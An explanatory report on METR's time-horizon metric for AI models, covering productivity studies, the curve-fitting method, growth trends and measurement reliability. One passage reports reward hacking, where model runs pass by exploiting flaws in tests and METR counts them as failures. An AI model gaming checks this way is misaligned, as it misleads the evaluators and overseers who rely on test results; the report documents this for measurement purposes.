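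For *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR asked all participants in the autumn to make the same script run faster. The script fine-tunes a model, which means training an existing model further on new data. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave everyone eight hours of active working time. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

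Because everyone had an AI model, nobody had to work by hand, and METR avoided the problem that had spoiled its second trial. But the result only measures a newer model against an older one. It doesn't show how much faster either group was than people without AI, so it can't be compared with Kwa's estimate or the 19% slowdown.

The task also suits AI unusually well. Anyone can check whether a script runs faster, and participants did not have to decide what was worth doing. Anthropic considers Claude better than skilled humans at this kind of work, optimising a step inside a clearly defined experiment. A newer model might help much less with a vague question, where people spend much of their time working out what to measure. The recorded time also covers only human work, so the result leaves out how much computing each group used.

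METR calls the study a pilot and published it as a research note, which gets less review than its main papers. Still, a gain of this size from changing the model suggests that measurements of AI's effect on productivity go out of date quickly.

### What people report about their own speed

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview, a model staff could use before its release, as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower.

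METR's survey of 349 technical workers produced a median of 1.4 to 2 times. Unlike Anthropic, METR asked about value as well as speed. METR (2026) defined value as what a worker, their team or their leadership would find valuable, and speed as the difference in how long tasks take. People who spend their time on quick but unimportant tasks could honestly report a large gain in speed and a small one in value.

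The survey results probably differ because both the questions and the respondents were different. Anthropic's researchers had a stronger model and more practice with it. They also work for the company that makes it, so they may have been inclined to rate it favorably.

The 2025 trial is a reason to discount both results. Developers in the trial overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of roughly 1.4 or 1.5. An error of the same proportion would reduce Anthropic's fourfold gain to a little under threefold, which is close to Kwa's estimate. This agreement is weak support at best, because people who use agents all day may judge the speedup more accurately than the developers of early 2025 did, or less accurately because they have rarely done the same work by hand recently.

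### Review, testing and deciding what to build

Engineers spend some of the time they save on writing code checking it. An engineer who spent an hour a day reviewing code in 2024 would need eight hours a day to read eight times as much with the same care. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot keep up with what Claude writes. People can also read less carefully, or not at all, but Kwa suggests this could make the code even longer because nobody would be trimming it.

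Code that works may still need revision before it is fit to merge. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 study of code changes that AI agents wrote for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The changes had passed the benchmark's automatic tests, but the projects' maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them. An engineer who delegates such work still has to find out which changes are good enough to merge.

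Labs can hand part of the checking to AI. Anthropic reviewed past incidents on its website claude.ai and found that automated review by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them before they reached users. This is a useful gain, because human engineers had missed all of those bugs. The result doesn't show how often Claude raises false alarms, which also take up engineers' time.

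Some faults appear only when someone runs the code, and in AI research that can mean a long experiment on expensive chips. OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) found the same shift under way in other sciences, based on a survey of over 600 scientists. Respondents said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and strong demand for ways to verify AI's output.

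Humans still mostly decide what to build, which priorities to set and which results to pursue. When OpenAI sorted the text its agents produced by type of research activity, high-level planning made up very little of it. As agents take over the rest of the work, these decisions will fill more of a researcher's day, and writing code ten times faster does little to shorten them.

A trial outside the labs suggests that people who start more projects with AI may not finish more. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) recruited social scientists who did not yet use coding agents and gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two months of Claude Code. After six months, this group had started 14% more empirical projects than a control group but had not submitted or posted more papers. Six months is short for a paper in social science, so the extra projects may still lead to papers.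 Social scientists who had chosen to use agents themselves did produce more research than those who had not, but they may have been more productive to begin with. A lab that compares its keenest AI users with everyone else could likewise mistake an existing difference in productivity for an effect of AI.

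## How is a time horizon calculated?

METR calculates a model's time horizon by comparing how long tasks take skilled people with how often the model succeeds at them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. METR enlarged the set to 228 tasks in January 2026 but still calculates the horizon the same way.

### Choosing the tasks

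The original tasks came from three collections. The largest, HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), supplied 97 tasks that take people from one minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, supplied seven, and METR counts each as eight hours long. The other 66 are Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), single steps of software work that take from one to 30 seconds.

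METR wrote the SWAA tasks to extend the trend back to old models. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, scored zero on HCAST and RE-Bench, so those tasks could not show whether it was better than GPT-2. On SWAA, GPT-3 succeeded 65% of the time and GPT-2 40%.

One of the shortest tasks asks which of four files is a shell script (a list of commands for a computer to run). A person can pick "run.sh" in about three seconds. A medium-length task, at 56 minutes, is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a program that does it. One eight-hour task is to adapt a slow program that tests trades against past data so that it runs on a graphics chip. The goal is a thirtyfold speedup without losing any features.

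Each task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result. The method requires each result to be a pass or a fail, so METR sets a pass mark for tasks with a range of scores. For HCAST tasks, the mark is the target that people were also trying to reach. For RE-Bench tasks, it is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

### Timing people

METR collected more than 800 human attempts totaling 2,529 hours. Contractors did the longer tasks in the same software environment as the models. METR recorded their screens to prevent cheating and paid bonuses for success and speed. METR's own staff did the SWAA tasks in a web app with a more precise timer, because a delay of a few seconds would ruin the measurement of a two-second task.

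The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who completed it successfully. The geometric mean of *n* numbers is the *n*th root of their product. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. METR prefers the geometric mean because one very slow attempt could dominate an ordinary average. It estimates that ordinary averages would make its times about 25% longer.

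Failed attempts don't count towards a task's length, although people failed about half of their attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. Rein told AXRP that a failure reveals much less about a task than a success does. A contractor may fail because they had never used a particular tool, got bored, or gave up early to move on to a task more likely to earn a bonus.

Leaving out failed human attempts can make a task look shorter than it is. If one person finishes in two hours and two others give up after five, METR records two hours. For 21 HCAST tasks, METR had no usable human times, so its researchers estimated them.

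METR also calculated a time horizon for the contractors, using the same method as for models. It was only about an hour and a half, even though METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. METR thinks this figure is too low because so many of the failures came from how it paid them. A model with a longer horizon has therefore not necessarily overtaken the contractors.

### Running the models

Kwa and colleagues ran each model about eight times on each task, for a total of roughly 1,360 runs per model. METR now plans six runs per task. Repeated runs are necessary because a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next.

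Some runs pass only because the model exploited a flaw in the test, which researchers call reward hacking. METR looks for these runs and counts them as failures, which can lower the time horizon considerably. METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, but it would have been 3 hours 50 minutes if METR had counted reward hacks as successes.

METR groups closely related tasks, such as making a 3×3 crossword and a 5×5 one, into families. It gives each task in a family of *n* tasks a weight of 1/√*n*. Each task in a family of four has a weight of one half, so the whole family counts as much as two unrelated tasks.

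### Fitting the curve

Models pass nearly all the tasks that take people a few seconds and fail most of those that take many hours. METR fits a logistic curve, the same S-shaped curve as in the Epoch Capabilities Index, to the decline between these extremes:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))).

The symbols have these meanings:

- *p* is the predicted probability that the model succeeds at a task.
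- *t* is the length of the task, in human time.
- *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, in the same unit as *t*.
- β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.
- log₂ is the logarithm to base 2, so log₂ *h* − log₂ *t* is the number of times *t* must double to reach *h*. It is negative if the task is longer than the horizon.
- exp(*x*) is *e* to the power *x*, where *e* is about 2.718.

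If a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the difference between the logarithms is zero and *p* is 1/2, whatever the slope.

Because the formula uses logarithms, a step from one minute to two has the same effect as a step from four hours to eight. This assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for models by the same amount. Fithian and a co-author found that this is not true for tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes.

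METR knows *t* for each task and how often the model succeeded. A computer then searches for the values of *h* and β that make those results most likely. The quantity it maximises, as set out in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), is

Σ *w* [*S* log *p* + (1 − *S*) log(1 − *p*)],

where Σ means a sum over all the tasks, *S* is the share of runs in which the model succeeded, and *w* is the task's weight. A curve scores very badly here if it predicts near-certain success and the model fails. A few failures on very easy tasks can therefore make the whole fitted curve flatter.

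METR adapted this approach from item response theory, a set of methods for analysing exams. Exam researchers usually estimate question difficulty and candidate ability together, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does for benchmarks and models. METR instead measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans, so it can calculate each model's horizon separately, and adding a new model does not change the horizons of the others.

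### A worked example with GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. METR's original estimates were a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, or 137 minutes, and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to tdko, in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. These two numbers are enough to work out the slope. At 25 minutes, *p* is 0.8, so the exponential term in the formula must equal 1/0.8 − 1, or 0.25. This means that β times the difference between the logarithms is ln 4, where ln is the logarithm to base *e*:

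β = ln 4 / (log₂ 137 − log₂ 25) = 1.386 / 2.454 ≈ 0.565.

METR's own version of the formula uses ln in place of log₂, which makes β about 0.81 but leaves every prediction the same.

A 30-minute task is about 2.19 doublings shorter than GPT-5's horizon, so

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.565 × 2.19)) = 1 / (1 + 0.29) ≈ 0.78.

An eight-hour task is about 1.81 doublings longer than the horizon, so

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(0.565 × 1.81)) = 1 / (1 + 2.78) ≈ 0.26.

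The same calculation for other lengths shows how gradual the decline is:

| Length of task for a person | GPT-5's predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 78% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 30 hours | 11% |

GPT-5 should therefore fail more than one in five tasks that take a person half an hour, but complete about a quarter of those that take a full working day.

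### The confidence interval and the doubling time

A different selection of tasks would have given GPT-5 a somewhat different horizon. To estimate how different, METR uses a bootstrap, which means drawing random samples from the data it already has. It draws task families, then tasks within those families, then runs of those tasks. The same item can be drawn more than once, so a sample may repeat some tasks and omit others. METR then refits the curve to each sample.

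Kwa and colleagues drew 10,000 bootstrap samples and calculated a horizon from each. The middle 95% of these horizons form the 95% confidence interval, which for GPT-5 ran from about 1 hour to 4.5 hours. The bootstrap doesn't change the human times, so the interval doesn't account for any errors in them.

To find the doubling time, METR takes the models that were the best available when they came out. It plots the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line:

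log₂ *h* = *a* + *b* × (release date).

The slope *b* is the number of doublings per day, so the doubling time is 1/*b* days. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days, or just under seven months, with a confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

The interval for the doubling time is much narrower, in proportion, than the one for GPT-5's horizon. If a bootstrap sample contains unusually easy tasks, every model's horizon goes up, so the trend line moves up but its slope stays about the same. This is why METR trusts its doubling time more than any one model's horizon.

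An error in the doubling time would change a forecast more than an error in the horizons. For example, Kwa and colleagues extrapolate from o1, an OpenAI model with a horizon of 39 minutes, to a horizon of one working month (167 hours). If every horizon were half as long as measured, the forecast date would be 0.6 years later, whereas a doubling time twice as long would make it 4.8 years later.

### How the 50% and 80% horizons are related

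METR reads the 80% horizon off the same curve. Rearranging the formula gives

80% horizon = *h* / 2^(1.386/β).

With GPT-5's slope of 0.565, the 80% horizon is about 5.5 times shorter than the 50% horizon. With a slope of 1, it would be 52 minutes, only 2.6 times shorter. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were typically four to six times shorter and doubled every 204 days, almost the same as the 207 days for 50% horizons.

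That agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because METR calculates the 80% horizon from the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, *h* and β, so results on very hard tasks also affect the estimate for easy ones. Suppose an updated model does better than GPT-5 on long tasks and no worse on short ones. The fit might raise *h* to three hours and flatten the slope β to 0.45. The 80% horizon would then fall from 25 minutes to 21, even though the model had not become less reliable at any task length.

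In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) considers a simpler explanation for why success falls with task length. If a model has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute the task would take a human, its success rate halves with every additional *h* of task length. The 80% horizon would then always be about a third of the 50% horizon, or 44 minutes for GPT-5. METR's 80% horizons are shorter than that, and its researchers found that the logistic curve fits their data better. This may be because the data mix tasks with different failure rates, a possibility Rein raised on AXRP.

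The 80% in an 80% horizon is also an average success rate over easy and hard tasks of the same length. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a LessWrong post, interpreted it as the success rate on a task of typical difficulty for its length. In a reply, METR's side said its method is closer to picking a task of that length at random. The hard tasks pull the average down, so the model may succeed considerably more than 80% of the time on a task of typical difficulty.

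The formula gives GPT-5 a 99% horizon of about half a minute, but METR does not report horizons at that level. It estimates that measuring them would require around 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% broken or wrongly scored. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of errors, no model could reach a 99% success rate at any length.

### Why METR measures difficulty in human time

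METR could have rated tasks by how hard people find them, how many people can do them or how much education they require. Rein thinks other benchmarks already cover this kind of difficulty, and that it misses much of what models get wrong. In his example, models can answer mathematics Olympiad questions that very few people can, yet have struggled with chores slightly harder than booking a flight.

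METR times people who already have the right expertise, to try to take expertise out of the measure. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, pointed out that multiplying 67 by 34 by hand therefore has about the same length as solving a simple differential equation, though far fewer people can solve the equation. Each takes a few minutes if you know how. This would be a serious flaw in a measure of intelligence, but it matters less here because current models seldom fail for lack of expert knowledge.

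Rein would ideally measure something like the number of actions a task requires. METR has tried this, but found actions hard to define and learned little from counting them. The time a human takes to complete the task is a practical substitute, and it predicted success fairly well. The average success rate across models fell almost in a straight line as the logarithm of human time rose, with an R² of about 0.8.

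The price of the work is another possible measure, but prices reflect scarce expertise as well as time. Rein notes that in the 1940s, people would have had to pay for a lot of human labour to multiply ten-digit numbers, which machines could soon do easily. When OpenAI tested models on paid freelance jobs, it found no correlation between a job's price and how often models succeeded. This also casts doubt on human time as a measure, because expensive jobs presumably take longer. One of the main developers of METR's method says he still doesn't know why there was no correlation.

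Human time also has the advantage of applying to almost any task. Ord calls it a "common currency" for comparing very different kinds of work. Its main drawback is the cost of having someone do each new task before METR can place it on the scale. *BRIDGE (2026)* proposes estimating human times from AI models' results, calibrated against tasks that people have already done. Rein says METR has not tested every alternative, so human time may not be the best measure.

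### What a two-hour horizon does not mean

A model with a two-hour horizon may consistently succeed at some two-hour tasks and consistently fail at others. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had results that varied between runs on the rest. If an agent fails at a task of this length, trying again may well be a waste of time.

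The time horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR found similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where a model must operate a computer by looking at the screen.

An AI that completes a two-hour task does not save an employee two hours. Kwa and colleagues took a handful of issues from one of METR's codebases and compared how long contractors and the staff who maintained the code took to resolve them. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One issue, which involved adding simple comments to ten files, took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 93. The models performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and much worse than the maintainers' times would predict. The sample was tiny, but it suggests that a task METR would count as two hours might take someone who knows the code between 7 and 24 minutes.

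People also have to explain the task, check the result and deal with failures. METR says calculating the time saved would require detailed records of how people spend their time with AI. It also warns that doubling the horizon does not double the work people can hand over, because a better model may need help less often but fail in more complicated ways.

Suppose it takes 30 minutes to write the instructions for a task and check the agent's work, and the agent succeeds half the time. When it fails, the person does the task by hand. A freelancer who would need two hours alone spends an average of 90 minutes with the agent, 30 on instructions and checking and 60 on doing the task by hand, which saves half an hour. A maintainer who could do the same task alone in 20 minutes would spend an average of 40 minutes with the agent, twice as long.

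## How fast has the time horizon grown?

The longest time horizon METR has published rose from about one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026. METR changed its tasks twice in between, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The growth rate is more reliable. Since about 2024 the horizon has doubled every three to four months, compared with every seven months in METR's first long-run estimate.

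### From one hour to 27 hours

METR has used three suites of tasks: the original, then Time Horizon 1.1 (January 2026), and then a suite of much longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November 2026. The table gives the time horizon estimates in hours, ordered by model release date, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | November 2026 suite |
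|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.9 (0.5 to 1.6) | 1.0 (0.5 to 1.8) | |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 (1.1 to 4.7) | 3.6 (2.0 to 8.0) | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 (1.8 to 21) | 5.3 (2.8 to 12) | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | | about 12 (5.3 to 66) | |
| Claude Mythos Preview | | at least 16 (8.5 to 55) | |
| Best public models, November 2026 | | | up to 27 |

The first three models have two estimates because METR evaluated them on both suites. Cotra, who works at METR, gave the figure for Opus 4.6 on 5 March 2026. Two days earlier, METR had corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, so the January estimates for the older models may be slightly off.

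The intervals became much wider as the models improved. On Time Horizon 1.1, the top of the interval is about three times the bottom for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and twelve times the bottom for Opus 4.6. To find the length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs many tasks that the model fails, and it was running out of them. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. In May 2026, when it added Mythos Preview to its chart, METR marked all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. It listed Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", but the interval starts at 8.5 hours, so the true figure could be below 16.

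The November suite raised this ceiling. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as open-ended tasks that call for judgement. The 27-hour figure excludes the open-ended tasks. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that METR mostly estimated how long people would need for the new tasks instead of timing them. It also cites The Information, which describes OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as able to finish tasks that take a person about a work week. That would overstate the 27-hour result, if that is what it refers to, since a work week is about 40 hours.

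The table does not show how fast the horizon grew in 2026. Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025 with a horizon of 5.3 hours on Time Horizon 1.1. A year later the best public models reached 27 hours on the new suite. That is a fivefold rise, whereas a doubling time of 3.6 months would mean a tenfold one. But the two figures come from different tasks, and a growth rate is only reliable if every model is measured on the same, or nearly the same, tasks. If models find the new tasks harder than old ones of the same length, Opus 4.5 would have a shorter horizon on the new suite, and the true rise would be larger than fivefold.

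### How new tasks changed the trend

METR's switch to Time Horizon 1.1 shows how much the choice of tasks can matter. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The new tasks came from HCAST and had passed METR's quality checks too late for the 2025 paper. It removed or revised tasks mostly because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or models could easily cheat. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which made the estimates for the best models more precise. The upper end of Opus 4.5's confidence interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times its estimated horizon.

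METR then calculated the doubling time on both suites, for three periods:

| Models released | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The two figures in the top row agree partly because METR reused the original estimates for the oldest models (GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5) instead of testing them again.

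Measured growth over the more recent periods was faster with the new tasks, because they lowered the horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones. The estimate for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and the estimate for Opus 4.5 rose from 289 minutes to 320, although neither model had changed. These two models came out about 986 days apart. On the original suite, the later model's horizon is about 54 times the earlier one's, which is 5.7 doublings, or one every 172 days. On the new suite, Time Horizon 1.1, it is about 91 times as long, which is 6.5 doublings, or one every 151 days. METR's own trend lines, which use more models, show a larger difference between the suites, partly because GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%.

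METR also changed the software that runs the tests, but this had little effect. METR ran three models on the new tasks with both the old and the new software. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with the new, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had horizons of 56 and 57 minutes.

METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty because it had no strict rule for choosing them, though it considers the new suite better overall. Still, no single mix of software tasks is correct, so the doubling times of 165 and 131 days are each valid for the suite they came from. A horizon that doubles every 165 days grows 4.6-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 131 days grows 6.9-fold.

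### Did growth speed up, or was the first estimate wrong?

New tasks cannot explain the whole change in the doubling time. On the original suite alone, the doubling time falls from 196 days for all models to 109 days for those released since 2024. The seven-month figure was an average over a slower early period and a faster recent one. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues noted that the horizon might have doubled every four months in 2024. This was based on only six data points, according to *metr time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post from early 2026.

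The main finding of METR's original chart was a doubling time of seven months, and four months was a tentative estimate for the newest models. Faisal and Newsroom America both report four months as the main finding, which makes the 3.6 months of November 2026 look like almost no change.

Estimates for short periods vary a lot. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for the year to date, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that models might reach a time horizon of eight hours by then, but GPT-5 reached a little over two. He concluded that progress was probably somewhat faster than before, but not much. Within half a year, METR had new tasks and results for several better models, and growth on its chart appeared to be roughly twice as fast.

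The November figure of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is almost exactly what the original suite gave for models since 2024 and implies slower growth than the 89 days from Time Horizon 1.1. The simplest reading is that growth sped up once, around 2024, and has since continued at about the same rate. The 89-day figure was probably due partly to the particular tasks METR had added. None of these numbers is good evidence that growth sped up again in 2026.

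Steady improvement could also look like a speed-up if difficulty for AI did not rise evenly with the time tasks take humans. Fithian found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models, so a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If models improved steadily, their time horizon would therefore grow quickly from 2 to 30 minutes and then more slowly.

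Growth in the time horizon has sped up. On the original suite, the horizon rose from 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 39 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. That sevenfold rise took 21 months, although most of it was in the easy range. The next sevenfold rise, to 289 minutes for Opus 4.5, was entirely outside that range and took less than 12 months. Correcting for the uneven scale would make the speed-up larger.

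Errors in the human times are another possible explanation. ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for failed human attempts, tasks that only a few people had tried and tasks with estimated times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The analysis could not rule out that METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which would understate the length of long tasks relative to short ones and distort the doubling time.

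The case for faster growth is weaker for the 80% time horizon. A commenter on the LessWrong post thought it had stagnated after GPT-4, risen quickly as labs expanded their use of reinforcement learning, a training method, and returned to its earlier pace after o3, released in April 2025. This is one person's reading of a chart, and METR's two-parameter curve can lower the 80% horizon when a model improves only at long tasks. But forecasters who care about reliable work should not assume that the 80% horizon also doubles every 3.6 months.

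### Epoch AI's test for a speed-up

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a speed-up in four measures: METR's time horizon, the Epoch Capabilities Index, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML V2, a benchmark on which models write machine-learning code.

For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight types of curve to the early data and checked how well each one predicted later results. It then added one more data point and repeated the process, judging the curves mainly on their predictions for the following six months. The simplest curve was a straight line, which means steady progress. Epoch AI used the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line for that measure means a constant doubling time. Other curves bent upwards, and the most extreme reached infinity on a particular date.

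A single straight line did poorly on three of the four measures. The best predictions came from two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in 2024, write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Their line began higher and rose two to three times as fast. For example, if reasoning models had a doubling time of four months, other models would have a doubling time of eight to twelve months.

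Epoch AI also checked whether progress only seemed to speed up because labs were releasing models more often. It filled in the days between releases with a gradual rise and got the same result. However, several of the upward-bending curves fit the data nearly as well as the pair of lines, so the test shows that progress sped up, but not exactly how fast it is now.

METR's trend line assumes a constant doubling time. METR defends this choice with a comparison from March 2025, in which an exponential curve fitted better than a hyperbolic one. That comparison covered models from 2019 onward and ended before most reasoning models existed. Epoch AI's test covered models from 2023 onward and included another year of reasoning models, so it is the better guide to whether the rate has changed.

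On WeirdML V2, Epoch AI found no speed-up, and a single straight line made the best predictions. One possible reason is that models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, conditions that labs have not trained them for. Another is that the benchmark has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a change. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, so Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

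### Why growth may have sped up

The main candidate causes are reasoning models, reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks and higher spending on each run. Their effects are hard to separate, both because labs adopted all three within a few months of each other and because the three are linked. Labs train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, and writing out the reasoning makes each run cost more.

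The best evidence that reasoning models caused the speedup is Epoch AI's pair of trend lines, but the timing is less clear. According to *metr time horizons now 10x year*, the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise about twice as fast in early 2024, several months before o1 was released. If that date is right, reasoning models cannot have started the change. But if they caused a sudden jump late in the year, as Epoch AI's two lines suggest, a trend line allowed only one change in slope might place that change too early.

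Reinforcement learning rewards a model for attempts that succeed. It works best when a program can check the answer, because the model can practise on a great many problems at little cost. This would explain why progress sped up in coding and mathematics. It would also explain why Epoch AI found no speed-up on WeirdML V2, if labs have not trained models to work under its restrictions.

By August 2025, as ryan_greenblatt points out, labs had greatly expanded reinforcement learning and completed several training runs much larger than GPT-4's, but progress still came in fairly small steps.

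Based on the reinforcement-learning explanation, *metr time horizons now 10x year* predicted that growth would start slowing in 2026 and return to a seven-month doubling time in 2027. The reason is that a lab can quickly expand a kind of training only while it uses a small part of the lab's computing power. METR's November figure shows no clear slowdown so far. This is some evidence against the prediction, but labs may have had more room to expand reinforcement learning than the post assumed.

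The third explanation is that models do better because people spend more on each run. An agent with a larger budget can reason for longer, try several solutions and test each one, so it will finish harder tasks. The same post attributes this view to Toby Ord and notes that Ryan Greenblatt has disputed it. If Ord is right, some of the growth in the horizon comes from higher spending, and growth should slow when a run becomes too expensive to be worth it.

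METR says its original tests gave models enough computing power for their performance to level off, so the horizon did not grow simply because METR cut older models off too early. But newer models may keep improving up to a much higher level of spending, and METR's chart does not correct for that. A fairer test would compare old and new models at the same cost per task. WeirdML V2 comes close to this by limiting the number of attempts. It shows no speed-up, which fits Ord's explanation and the reinforcement learning explanation equally well.

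Larger training runs are a less likely cause. Whitfill and colleagues, whom the LessWrong post cites, found that the computing power used for training had historically grown three- to fourfold a year, about as fast as the time horizon. The horizon then began to grow about tenfold a year, which over two years makes it about ten times as long as it would otherwise have been. According to the post, computing power grew no faster than before. This suggests labs found better ways to use their computing power, though it does not show which of the three changes mattered most.

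### Do horizons grow as fast in other kinds of work?

The widest comparison is METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which estimated horizons from the published results of nine existing benchmarks. Progress was exponential or slightly faster in every area it examined, but the rates varied a great deal:

| Kind of work | 50% time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
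| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | 50 to more than 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | no comparable figure | about 20 months |

METR's software tasks were therefore not unusual among intellectual tasks. Models were about two years behind at operating a computer but were improving at a similar rate. Poor tools may have been part of the problem. The OSWorld paper, which introduced a benchmark in which models work from screenshots, traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. Inaccurate clicks do not explain the equally short horizons on WebArena, where models can read the text of web pages directly.

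Self-driving was the clear exception. Its time horizon doubled every 20 months, or grew about 50% a year, compared with about tenfold a year at METR's current rate for software. The comparison is rough because METR had to use a different method for Tesla.

A time horizon makes no sense in some areas, such as answering questions about videos. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but a longer video does not necessarily require more steps, since the answer may depend on a single moment. METR left such benchmarks out of its main comparison.

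The estimates are much less precise than METR's figures for software. For many benchmarks, METR had only the published overall score, which is not enough to fit both the horizon and the slope of the curve, so it assumed a slope of 0.6, close to GPT-5's on the original suite, and found the horizon that would produce that score. Some human times were also rough; for one set of mathematics problems, Thomas Kwa of METR timed himself.

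The comparison is also biased towards areas where AI improves quickly. Benchmark tasks are usually cheap to run and score, so they are easy to use for reinforcement learning. METR adds that researchers may tend to publish benchmarks for skills that models are about to acquire. The comparison includes almost none of the skills needed by managers and nurses, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. It dates from July 2025, so it cannot show whether computer use has kept pace with software since then.

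Growth can also be slower in work close to METR's own tasks. *weirdml time horizons*, a LessWrong post, estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months for WeirdML, with an interval of 4.4 to 6.8. It used human times supplied by language models and adjusted them with its author's own estimates for three tasks. These times could easily be wrong, but even the lower end of the interval is longer than METR's 3.6 months. Naam argues that the 80% horizon on tasks OpenAI's researchers give to AI also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

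## How far can the time-horizon figures be trusted?

METR's time horizons are rough as absolute numbers. For one leading model of early 2026, reasonable ways of analysing the same test runs gave horizons from about 5 to 12 hours. The growth rate is more reliable, because an error that affects old and new models equally does not change it. Much of the dispute is about whether the errors do affect them equally.

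### Long tasks that few people have done

In Time Horizon 1.1, METR had human baselines (measured times from people who did the task) for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, compared with six of 14 in the original suite. A researcher estimated the length of the rest, sometimes after asking an expert. Across the whole suite, 29% of tasks lack a valid human time, according to Fithian and his co-author, Drew Nguyen.

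Researchers' estimates of task length are noisy, and a single timed attempt is only slightly more accurate. In an analysis for METR (2026), Alexander Barry found that 80% of estimates were within a factor of four of a task's true length, as far as he could infer it, and 80% of individual human attempts were within a factor of about three. Most of the benefit of timing people comes from averaging several attempts. By Barry's figures, the average of four successful attempts would usually be within a factor of about 1.6.

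New baselines are expensive. Timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work. According to Transformer, METR paid $50 to $100 an hour for its HCAST baselines, plus bonuses of $25 to $150 an hour for fast and successful work. People failed about half of their attempts at METR's harder tasks. At that failure rate, and if failures took as long as successes, METR would pay roughly $400,000 to $1.1 million for 6,400 hours of work. It would also have to find experts who could spare most of a week for a single task.

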